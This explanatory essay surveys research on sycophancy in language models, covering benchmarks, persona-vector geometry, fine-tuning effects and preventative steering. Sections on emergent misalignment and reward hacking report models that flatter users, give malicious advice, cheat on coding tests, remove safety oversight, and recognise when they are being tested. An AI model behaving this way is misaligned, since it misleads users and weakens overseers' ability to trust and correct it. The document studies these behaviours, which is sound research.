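Many requests to chatbots have no correct answer that a sycophantic model could abandon. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called ELEPHANT for these cases. The paper uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can protect the user's face by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that feels like criticism or pressure. The paper defines social sycophancy as doing either to excess.

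ELEPHANT covers five behaviours and compares the answers of eight models, including GPT-4o, with human answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice. To measure moral endorsement, it uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and counts how often a model says the poster was not at fault when the forum had blamed them.

| Behaviour | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
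| Emotional validation | Telling someone that it is completely understandable to feel anxious about an unanswered text | 76% | 22% |
| Moral endorsement | Excusing a user who left rubbish hanging in a tree because the park had no bins | 42% | – |
| Indirect language | Offering some "strategies that might help" instead of telling the user what to do | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action | Suggesting better communication with a partner when leaving may be necessary | 53% | 17% |
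| Accepting the framing | Giving tips for becoming fearless to someone whom a car nearly hit | 90% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the human figures are a comparison, not a standard of correctness. Reassuring an anxious person is often right, and a blunt stranger on the internet isn't always a better adviser. But the results show that a model's sycophancy depends on the test. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT, although Fanous and colleagues had earlier ranked it the most sycophantic.

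Later versions of the benchmark group the behaviours differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses four categories: validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy. It measures moral sycophancy with pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides, much as Buchan pairs opposite opinions.

The extraction prompts for the persona vector probably elicit some of these behaviours much more than others. They are most likely to elicit moral endorsement and acceptance of the user's framing, because they tell the model to adopt the user's viewpoint and make users feel that their opinions are always correct. The prompts mention validating the user's views, but not their feelings. Emotional validation was rare in the responses that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for extraction, and they attribute this partly to their prompts.

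The candid answers used to extract the vector probably hedge more than the flattering ones. If so, the vector points away from hedging, and an evasive answer that avoids upsetting the user could score low on sycophancy.

Indirect action is harder to predict. None of the prompts contains an instruction for it, but a model that tends to please users might avoid telling someone in a bad relationship to leave. Researchers could settle these questions by steering a model with the persona vector and scoring each ELEPHANT behaviour separately.

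### The case for a broad direction

A vector that mixes flattery with giving in to the user may still be useful for monitoring, because a warning that the answer may not be candid applies to both. A monitor that detects only false agreement would miss a chatbot that calls a reckless business plan visionary, since the plan may contain no false statement.

There is also evidence that the forms of sycophancy often rise together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses a questionnaire to measure several facets, including obsequiousness and excitement. In all four of its studies, models with prompts that made them highly sycophantic scored higher on every facet. Researchers use similar prompts to elicit sycophancy for a persona vector, so a broad vector may reflect a real cluster of behaviours. On this view, the excitement in the vector is partly a feature of sycophancy as people perceive it,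 not just contamination. But prompts that ask for sycophancy in general will tend to raise every form at once, whereas training could raise one form alone.

A monitor that uses one direction for several kinds of sycophancy is less sensitive to answers that show only one kind. With the example vector $3u_A + 4u_P$, an answer that contains only sycophantic agreement registers at 60% of the strength it would have on a dedicated agreement direction. Separate monitors for agreement and praise avoid this loss but produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of candid answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag $1 - 0.95^2$, or almost 10%.

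A broad vector is harder to justify for steering, because subtracting it can remove things that users want. In the questionnaire research, people viewed excitement favourably, but not obsequiousness. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Vennemeyer and colleagues, finds excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's answers on moral reasoning tasks and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. It argues that whether praise is excessive depends on what the user did and how capable they are. A fixed vector pushes every answer by the same amount, so it would discourage deserved praise, such as for a child's first correct proof, as much as excessive praise. A developer could instead use the broad direction to find suspicious conversations, then read them to decide which narrower behaviour to correct.

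## How similar is the sycophancy direction to the directions for malice and hallucination?

Follow-up studies of persona vectors don't seem to report cosine similarities between the sycophancy, malice and hallucination vectors. Related measurements suggest that the three overlap more than random directions would, but don't show by how much. It's unclear whether the sycophancy and malice vectors point partly the same way or partly in opposite directions.

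### Three meanings of "correlated"

When researchers call two traits correlated, they may mean any of these:

- The trait vectors point in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity.
- Projections onto the two vectors rise and fall together across prompts or answers.
- The behaviours change together, so that training a model to flatter also makes it more malicious, for example.

None of these implies the others. To find out whether behaviours change together, researchers have to train models, but the link between cosines and projections is a matter of algebra. Let $u$ and $v$ be two trait vectors of length one, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of entries varies together. The correlation between the projections is

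$$\mathrm{corr}(h \cdot u,\; h \cdot v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}.$$

If activations varied independently and by the same amount in every direction, this would equal the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$. In practice they vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that one direction $e$ has 21 times the variance of every other direction. Suppose also that the sycophancy and malice vectors are at right angles to each other, but each has a cosine of 0.3 with $e$. The correlation between their projections is then

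$$\frac{20 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{1 + 20 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{1.8}{2.8} \approx 0.64.$$

If $e$ represents how emotional a conversation is, monitors for sycophancy and malice would often both give high readings in the same conversations, even though their vectors have zero cosine similarity.

### What counts as a large cosine?

The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random directions. If we represent both as unit vectors and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other. That vector's $d$ squared entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. Each entry is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so random cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

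Activations in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct have 3,584 entries, so the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Against this baseline, a cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from zero and almost certainly not due to chance.

But this baseline is too lenient, because trait vectors aren't random directions. The difference in activations between two sets of answers tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. Vectors from the same pipeline may also share whatever its prompt template adds, such as the effect of playing an unusual role.

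*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter baseline. It covers 385 trait directions extracted from layer 20 of the same Qwen model, the layer at which the 2025 work steered Qwen's sycophancy. In a principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most, the largest component accounted for 36.6% of the variance. If the directions are equally long and their average is close to zero, the average squared cosine between them is at least about $0.366^2$, or 0.134, so a typical cosine between two of these traits is at least 0.36 in size.

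The average cosine between the traits' directions is only 0.003, but the traits may still be related. Each direction runs between two opposites, such as joyful and miserable, and swapping the ends reverses the sign of its cosines, so large positive and negative values can cancel out in the average.

A cosine of 0.3 between the sycophancy and malice vectors would be 18 standard deviations from zero under the random baseline, but it would not be unusual for two traits in this model. *PERSONA* reports much higher cosines between some personality vectors, such as 0.751 for "calm" and "dependable" and 0.635 for "outgoing" and "careless". It attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text.

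We also need to know how similar two vectors for the same trait are. These comparisons provide a rough scale:

| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two random directions with 3,584 entries | typically within 0.017 of zero |
| Two of the 385 traits from Geng and colleagues | typically at least 0.36 in size (estimated from the largest component) |
| "Calm" and "careless" in *PERSONA* | −0.714 |
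| Malice in OLMo-3-7B, elicited through descriptions, dialogues or stories | below 0.5 |
| The same trait in OLMo-3-7B, with answers filtered by different judges | at least 0.93 |

The last two rows come from Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The format of the prompts changes the malice vector so much that a low cosine between one paper's malice vector and another's sycophancy vector may only reflect the different prompts.

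Shared formatting can have the opposite effect. *Who's asking?* (2024), a paper on how user personas affect a model's refusals, computed persona vectors from examples with "Yes" or "No" answers. Vectors that predicted "Yes" had higher cosines than vectors that predicted "No", regardless of persona. The paper also compared persona vectors with a refusal vector at layer 13. The average cosine across personas was 0.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the cosine for a selfish persona was 0.88.

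The comparison also depends on the layer, as it did for the two kinds of agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues compared. For Qwen, the recommended layer is 16 for hallucination and 20 for sycophancy, and the vectors change direction sharply at layer 20. Comparing the two recommended vectors would therefore mix the difference between the traits with the difference between the layers.

A fair comparison would use vectors from the same model, layer and prompt template, and would include many other traits. Finding that malice was among the five traits most similar to sycophancy, out of 240, would be much more informative than a cosine similarity of 0.3 on its own.

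### The closest published comparison

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares directions for seven traits, with honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in one group and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence in another. Cosine similarities tend to be positive within each group and negative between them. This pattern appears in all the models the paper compares, most clearly in Gemma and least clearly in Qwen.

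The seven traits don't include malice or hallucination, but some are related to them. Power-seeking is plausibly related to malice, and the definition of hallucination that Izawa and colleagues use includes trying to seem confident. The sycophancy direction also tends to point away from the directions for honesty and harmlessness. From this, we might expect it to have a positive cosine with the directions for both malice and hallucination.

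This is weak evidence. A malice vector is exactly the reverse of a harmlessness vector only if the two come from the same contrast. A model can also be unhelpful without being malicious, or overconfident without inventing facts. The grouping could reflect a single component for how desirable the behaviour is, which would make any two undesirable traits look similar.

Studies of personality traits leave the same gap, including Jain and colleagues' *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That paper found noticeable overlap between the directions for some traits, such as agreeableness and openness. Steering worked much less well when the researchers made all the directions perpendicular to one another, so they did this only for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Some of the overlap therefore seems to help produce the traits.

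### Most differences lie along a few axes

*The Assistant Axis* covers a much larger set of 240 traits. It extracts a vector for every trait from each of three models, using contrasting system prompts like those in the 2025 work, and runs a principal component analysis on each model's vectors. Although the models' activations have thousands of entries, four components account for 70% of the variance between traits in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven do in Llama 3.3 70B.

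These figures give another estimate of how similar trait vectors usually are. If four components hold 70% of the variance, as in Gemma and Qwen, the average squared cosine is at least $0.7^2/4$, so a typical cosine is at least 0.35 in size. For Llama, with seven components, it is at least $\sqrt{0.7^2/7}$, or about 0.26. These estimates assume vectors of equal length and apply after subtracting the average trait vector. The Gemma and Qwen estimate is close to the one based on the work of Geng and colleagues, who used a smaller model and different traits.

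The main components have recognisable meanings, judging by the traits at either end:

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | calm, methodical / edgy, zealous | calm, serious / edgy, manic | diplomatic, supportive / petty, bitter |
| Second | literal, understated / charismatic, curious | literal, grounded / eloquent, artistic | reserved, detached / dramatic, poetic |
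| Third | accommodating, empathetic / dominant, arrogant | benevolent, accommodating / cynical, callous | accessible, forgiving / bombastic, erudite |

In all three models, the first component runs roughly from traits that developers want in an assistant to traits that they discourage. The researchers don't list where sycophancy falls. It might be at the discouraged end with malice and hallucination, since developers discourage all three, but the traits in the table suggest that its position may depend on the model. In Llama, a sycophantic character would probably be at the end with diplomatic and supportive traits, and a malicious one at the opposite end, with bitter ones. In Gemma and Qwen, gushing praise and open cruelty might both count as the opposite of calm.

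A single cosine can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose that sycophancy has coordinates of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.4 on three components, and that malice has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. If the vectors have length one and nothing else in common, their cosine is

$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.08.$$

The two traits are similar on the first two components and opposed on the last, which might represent warmth. They have much in common even though the cosine similarity between their directions is close to zero.

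Geng and colleagues found related axes and compared them with human judgments. They used 77.4 million ratings from an online quiz in which volunteers rated fictional characters on hundreds of traits. For every pair of traits, they calculated how strongly the ratings correlated across about 2,000 characters. They then extracted a direction for each trait by having Qwen answer as characters from each end of the scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning".

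The similarities between Qwen's directions closely matched the correlations in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Part of the match came from the characters' names. For 220 traits whose directions the researchers could also extract without names, the correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without them. None of 10,000 random rearrangements produced a correlation as high as 0.635.

The main axes in Qwen correspond to social warmth and intellectual competence. If persona vectors follow the same pattern, the warmth axis should make the cosine between sycophancy and malice more negative, because a flatterer is warm and a malicious character is cold. Hallucination is harder to place on these axes, because a model that invents facts is incompetent but writes as if it were competent.

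The evidence conflicts on whether the cosine similarity between the sycophancy and malice directions should be positive or negative. Both traits are undesirable, which suggests a positive cosine, but they differ in warmth, which suggests a negative one. The sign in a particular model probably depends on whether desirability or warmth has more influence at the layer used.

### What the vectors have in common

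Another approach is to break each persona vector down into simpler parts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extracted the vectors for all three traits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared these vectors with features learned by a crosscoder, a network that represents the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of directions. Their crosscoder had 131,072 features and used the middle layers of Llama and Qwen3-8B.

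The dictionary feature most similar to the sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.38 with it. The closest matches for the malice and hallucination vectors had cosines of 0.35 and 0.26. The researchers call these values low and conclude that the persona vectors don't just duplicate features in the dictionary. All three values are still far above chance, because the largest of 131,072 random cosines in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would be only about 0.07.

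The squared cosine between a vector and a feature is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along that feature. By this measure, the best-matching feature accounts for about 14% of the sycophancy vector, 12% of the malice vector and 7% of the hallucination vector. Most of each vector lies in other directions, which fits the evidence that the sycophancy vector is a mixture.

The malice and hallucination vectors shared a feature for theatrical prose, but it can account for only a small part of the cosine between them. A shared feature contributes the product of its cosines with the two vectors. The highest cosines these vectors had with any feature were 0.35 and 0.26, so the contribution is at most $0.35 \times 0.26$, or about 0.09.

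The shared feature may reflect how a model plays a character more than it reflects malice or hallucination. *The Assistant Axis* reports that steering a model far from its usual assistant persona often produces a mystical, theatrical style. Any prompt that gives the model an unusual role might therefore activate this feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also translated the sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen. They took the Llama features most similar to the vector and averaged the corresponding directions in Qwen, giving closer matches more weight. Steering Qwen with this average produced sycophancy much like Llama's. A combination of features can therefore reproduce the behaviour, even though no single feature closely matches the vector. Comparing the full sets of features used for sycophancy, malice and hallucination would be worthwhile, because several small overlaps could add up to a sizeable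 cosine similarity between the vectors.

### How the vectors develop during pretraining

If two traits share a representation, their vectors might appear at the same time and change in similar ways during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some evidence by extracting vectors for malice, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. They did not study hallucination.

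Usable vectors appeared very early, but the traits didn't all develop together. The effect of steering towards malice levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that malice is simple and common online, while humour requires a better grasp of context.

They then mapped all the vectors in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which preserves the original distances between points as closely as possible. The four traits were already separate at the earliest points. The malice and impoliteness vectors followed parallel paths as training continued, which the researchers take as a hint that the representations of these two traits may be intertwined. The sycophancy vector stayed close to its starting point.

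This suggests that malice is more closely tied to impoliteness than to sycophancy, which is plausible because malicious answers are often rude and sycophantic ones rarely are. But the map is weak evidence about the angles between vectors, since two vectors can change in similar ways, and so follow parallel paths, while pointing in quite different directions.

The map also leaves out most of the movement. For vectors of length one, the distance between them is

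$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u, v)},$$

which is 1.41 for a right angle and 1.18 for a cosine of 0.3, roughly that between the earliest vectors and their final versions. If the figure of 0.3 is roughly right for sycophancy, its vector moved a long way during pretraining, mostly in dimensions that the map doesn't show. It may have stayed in place only on the map.

The researchers used a language model to label the answers behind each vector to see what had changed. For malice, they used four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. For sycophancy, they used three categories from the ELEPHANT benchmark: emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's premise.

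The mix of categories stayed fairly stable, partly because the researchers used the same kinds of prompts throughout. But sadism became more common early in training, and indirect sycophancy steadily declined. Two sycophancy vectors from different stages of training may therefore represent somewhat different behaviour, which may make their cosine similarities with the malice vector differ.

The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. They found usable vectors from the earliest available version onward, but that version had already completed 1.4% of pretraining, so they couldn't check whether vectors appear as early as in OLMo. The traits were more clearly separated on the map, and the vectors drifted less and tended to oscillate. Sadism again became more common, but indirect sycophancy did not decline.

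Malice vectors extracted before Apertus had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while early sycophancy vectors mostly still worked. In OLMo, steering towards either trait became less effective after preference training, but not after the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. We can't infer the angle between the vectors from this similarity, because the preference data may have discouraged both behaviours separately.

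### Steering towards two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues added two persona vectors at the same time to study how the traits interact. Their audit covers 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, including sycophancy, malice and hallucination. In Qwen3-8B, they tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits at layer 20, with a coefficient of 2.5 for each vector.

They sorted the pairs of traits by comparing each trait's score with the highest score it reached when steered alone. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. Both fell only when the model seldom showed either trait without steering, as is the case for sycophancy, malice and hallucination in Qwen. Among the 120 pairs of such traits, both stayed strong in 35, only one stayed strong in 45, and both fell in 40.

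It is tempting to read these results as a measure of similarity, with compatible traits pointing the same way and incompatible ones pointing in opposite directions. But the geometry is less simple. If two vectors both have length $L$ and their cosine is $c$, adding each with a coefficient of 2.5 moves the activation by a distance of

$$2.5L\sqrt{2 + 2c}.$$

The combined vector has a length of about $3.5L$ when the two vectors are perpendicular and $4.3L$ when their cosine is 0.5. Similar vectors reinforce each other, but they also push the model further from its normal range, where its answers may become incoherent. Opposed vectors partly cancel out. Both trait scores could therefore fall because the vectors are too similar or too different. The totals also include many pairs that don't involve sycophancy.

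In the audit, gpt-oss-20b refused to write malicious answers, so Zeng and colleagues extracted a malice vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less ethical. Adding this vector to the original model raised the malice score to as much as 61.6 out of 100. But its cosine similarity with a sycophancy vector from the original model would reflect differences between the two versions as well as between the two traits.

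### Do the projections rise together?

There doesn't seem to be a published correlation between projections onto the sycophancy, malice and hallucination vectors. The most relevant results concern other traits. Geng and colleagues took dialogue from 256 fictional characters they hadn't used to extract their trait directions, ran it through Qwen and projected the activations onto those directions. The personality profiles agreed with people's ratings, so projections onto two traits probably rise together, at least somewhat, when people tend to see both traits in the same characters.

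Answers to ordinary users may behave differently because they also depend on what the user asks. *The Assistant Axis* analysed 18,777 answers to requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real conversations that Anthropic used to test projection difference. The components that distinguish a model's roles accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the answers' content and syntax.

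If content also affects projections onto the trait vectors, two projections could rise together just because of the subject. For example, requests for fiction might produce more invented detail and more emotional language than requests for code. As with system prompts, researchers could rule this out by calculating correlations only among answers to the same request.

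## Do the traits change together when a model is fine-tuned?

The traits sometimes change together. When Anthropic trained a model on wrong answers to maths problems, sycophancy, malice and hallucination all increased. But training a model to be sycophantic seems to do little to make it malicious.

### Wrong answers to maths problems

Some of the datasets that Anthropic used to induce unwanted traits contain no examples of those traits. "Mistake GSM8K II", for instance, consists of maths questions with wrong answers (GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths problems). The model trained on it gave malicious, sycophantic and hallucinated responses. Anthropic calls this surprising, and it is, because the wrong answers are neither malicious nor sycophantic.

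The mistakes themselves seem to cause these changes. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports that mistaken medical advice also induced unwanted traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas normal medical answers induced none of the three. OLMo became sycophantic after training on preference data with almost no sycophantic examples, which may be a related case. Blank and colleagues discuss it alongside emergent misalignment as an example of unintended generalisation.

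The maths result is stronger evidence of a link between the traits than the cosine similarity between their vectors. Cosine similarity depends on the layer and the extraction prompts, and two vectors may be similar only because the same prompt template produced both. The maths dataset contains no such template, and training on it changed the model's behaviour, which cosine similarity does not measure.

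Part of the joint increase may still come from how the traits are defined. A model that has learned to give wrong answers will also correct fewer of its users' mistakes. A judge may count the wrong answers as hallucination and the missed corrections as sycophancy. The increase in malice is harder to explain this way, so it is the most informative of the three.

Even a real joint increase doesn't show that the increases have a common cause. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the model's average activation by a vector $\delta$. Each trait's projection then changes by the projection of $\delta$ onto that trait's vector. If the vectors for sycophancy, malice and hallucination ($v_S$, $v_M$ and $v_H$) are orthogonal unit vectors and $\delta = 2v_S + 2v_M + 2v_H$, all three projections rise by 2. All three can also rise because the vectors share a component and training moves the activations along it.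 The trait scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Training on the wrong answers may give the model a generally bad character, weaken earlier training that kept all three traits down, or push the model in three unrelated directions.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Anthropic says this finding inspired its datasets.

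*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

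The misalignment score is close to a measure of malice, because an answer counts toward it only if the answer shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, then steered with them. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other effective features related to sarcasm.

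Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including bad ones. In their account, training on wrong answers strengthens the characters that are more likely to give them, so the model also shows more of those characters' other behaviour.

Suppose a model starts out 98% likely to write as an honest expert, 1% likely to write as a careless person and 1% likely to write as a malicious one. The expert gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. After three wrong answers, by Bayes' theorem, the probability of the expert is about 5% and that of each of the other two is about 48%. Malice and carelessness have risen together only because both make wrong answers likely. Fine-tuning isn't literally this calculation, but the example shows how a single dataset can raise two unrelated traits.

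There is some evidence that different features produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it less accurate. An increase in both malice and hallucination could therefore come from separate features that the same training data strengthened. However, ten of the features most relevant to misalignment were more similar to one another than random features are, so they may not be fully separate.

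The harmful behaviours also tend to decrease together. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 35 small batches of correct health advice, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours declined with further training on correct data, though some did not fully return to their original levels.

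### When wrong answers don't make a model malicious

The source of the wrong answers seems to matter. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on about 5,000 poor human-written answers to maths questions. The models gave misaligned answers only when they had also become somewhat incoherent. Once the researchers set a limit on incoherence, misalignment was below 1%. Human mistakes may look careless, whereas those of a language model instructed to be wrong may look deliberately misleading. In the calculation above, human mistakes would then be stronger evidence for the careless person than for the malicious one.

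The effect also depends on the model. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the wrong advice from the OpenAI study. The misalignment and malice trait scores both stayed close to zero.

They then had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an openly evil assistant would. Training on these answers produced much higher scores for misalignment and malice. It left the models' MMLU scores almost unchanged, whereas training on the wrong advice lowered them. In these two models, the wrong advice seems to have reduced capability without creating a malicious character.

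This is hard to reconcile with the malice that Anthropic found after training on wrong maths answers, especially as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is one of the two models Anthropic used. The datasets cover different subjects, and their mistakes may differ in severity. Su and colleagues also define misalignment strictly, so they don't count answers that are merely wrong or rude. Whatever the reason, training on mistakes doesn't always increase all three traits together.

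The evil answers had a larger projection difference on the malice vector than the wrong advice, and training on them produced more malice. This fits the idea that wrong advice has little effect on malice unless it moves the model along that vector. The result isn't independent evidence of a link between malice and the other two traits.

### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model might find a way to pass its tests without writing a working program. Reward hacking can arise by accident, so it is a more realistic source of trouble than a dataset of deliberate mistakes.

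Wang and colleagues studied two models that cheated on coding tests. One was GPT-4o, which they trained on 6,000 examples of cheating. The other was a reasoning model from OpenAI's o3-mini family. It learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. They compared each with a similar model that didn't cheat.

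All the models scored 0% on the main misalignment metric. The researchers then looked for subtler problems with three more tests:

- whether the model confidently answers questions that require tools it doesn't have
- whether it removes safety oversight when this helps with its task
- whether it invents facts about events after its training data ends

The cheating GPT-4o did worse than its counterpart on all three, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its counterpart, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

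A score of zero doesn't mean that nothing relevant has changed in the model. Wang and colleagues think the feature could provide an early warning. They also found that, with mixed datasets, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. However, the feature could become a little more active without the model ever giving malicious answers.

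The results show that invented facts and a kind of deception can increase without any openly malicious answers. They don't show whether a model that learns to cheat on code also starts to flatter its users, because neither the main metric nor the three further tests measured sycophancy.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a connection. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, treat sycophancy and fabricated reasoning as two results of training with an imperfect reward. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the reward that the model receives. The survey calls the difference between them the proxy gap:

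$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

Training raises $\tilde r$, so it favours answers whose reward is higher than they deserve. If raters like both agreement and confident explanations, sycophancy and made-up explanations will both get too much reward. The two could then increase together even if their directions were at right angles, because the common cause would be in the reward and not in the model's activations. This can't explain the results with wrong maths answers, where the model learned from examples and not from a reward.

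### Does sycophancy training make a model malicious?

A dataset of mistakes might raise all three traits for reasons mostly unrelated to sycophancy. A more direct test is to train a model to be sycophantic and then measure the other traits. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, did something close to this with four open models from OpenAI and Alibaba, ranging from 20 to 235 billion parameters.

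They started from an existing set of questions with sycophantic answers and had GPT-5-mini write out each answer in full. After training the models on these answers, they used four tests:

- open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, which GPT-4o scored for alignment with human values
- factual questions with varying instructions or incentives to lie
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods
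- StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model helps with harmful requests

Misalignment increased by less than 5 percentage points on these measures. The open-ended questions come closest to testing malice, and TruthfulQA is related to hallucination, although repeating a common falsehood isn't quite the same as inventing a new one. This small increase is the best evidence that sycophancy can increase without the other traits increasing too.

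This evidence isn't conclusive, because we would also expect small increases if training had made the models only slightly more sycophantic. The training data seem to consist largely of agreement with users' opinions on politics and language-processing research, where a sycophantic answer may not be false. Training a model to confirm wrong medical claims might have wider effects.

Sycophancy training also made the models more sensitive to signs of being tested. Baek and colleagues found that three of the four became significantly better at distinguishing technical writing in the style of an AI researcher from ordinary users' writing. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so its test results could understate or overstate how much the training changed it.

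Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy and unsafe advice spread from one subject to another in different ways. Both follow their nearly linear relationship between the rate in the training subject, $p_{\mathrm{in}}$, and the rate in another subject, $p_{\mathrm{out}}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{in}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ is the slope. A smaller slope means that the behaviour increases more slowly outside the training subject.

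They compared training only the first three layers of a model with training only the last three. For unsafe advice, the slope from medicine to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 with the first layers and 0.37 with the last. If both lines had an intercept of −1, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 36% of the time with the first layers trained and 26% with the last. The slope was lower with the last layers for all ten pairs of subjects they tested.

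For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The slope was close to 1 in both cases, and models were about as sycophantic in new subjects as in the one they had trained on. Flattery may carry over more easily because it is much the same in any subject, whereas unsafe advice about medicine is quite different from unsafe advice about power tools. If one shared mechanism spread both behaviours, we would expect the choice of layers to affect both similarly. But unsafe advice isn't necessarily malicious, so the comparison with the malice vector is indirect.

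### How preventative steering works

Preventative steering, which adds the persona vector during fine-tuning instead of subtracting it afterwards, has four steps:

1. Extract the persona vector for the unwanted trait from the original model.
2. During fine-tuning, add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it processes each example.
3. Adjust the weights as usual, so that the training answers become more likely while the vector is present.
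4. Stop adding the vector once training is over.

It seems odd to prevent sycophancy by making a model more sycophantic, and Anthropic compares it to a vaccine. A simple model shows why it can work. Suppose that the activations have to move $r$ units along the trait's direction to fit the training data, and that steering supplies $a$ of them. The weights then have to supply only the rest:

$$w = r - a$$

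Suppose fitting the training data takes a shift of 3 units along the trait's vector. Without steering, training puts all 3 units into the weights, and the finished model has the trait. If steering supplies all 3 during training, the weights don't shift along the vector, and the model returns to normal when steering is removed. If steering supplies 2, the finished model keeps 1 unit of the trait.

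Anthropic found that preventative steering kept models well behaved when they were trained on data that would otherwise have induced unwanted traits. Chen and Arditi later tested whether it also lets a model learn what the data are meant to teach. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts that postdated its training data, with 20 rewordings of each. They expected this to increase hallucination, because the model previously had no basis for stating either a new fact or an invented one. Hallucination did increase, which shows that even accurate data can strengthen an unwanted trait.

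| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Subtracting the hallucination vector after training | 2.0 | 37% |
| Adding the hallucination vector during training | 1.25 | 79% |

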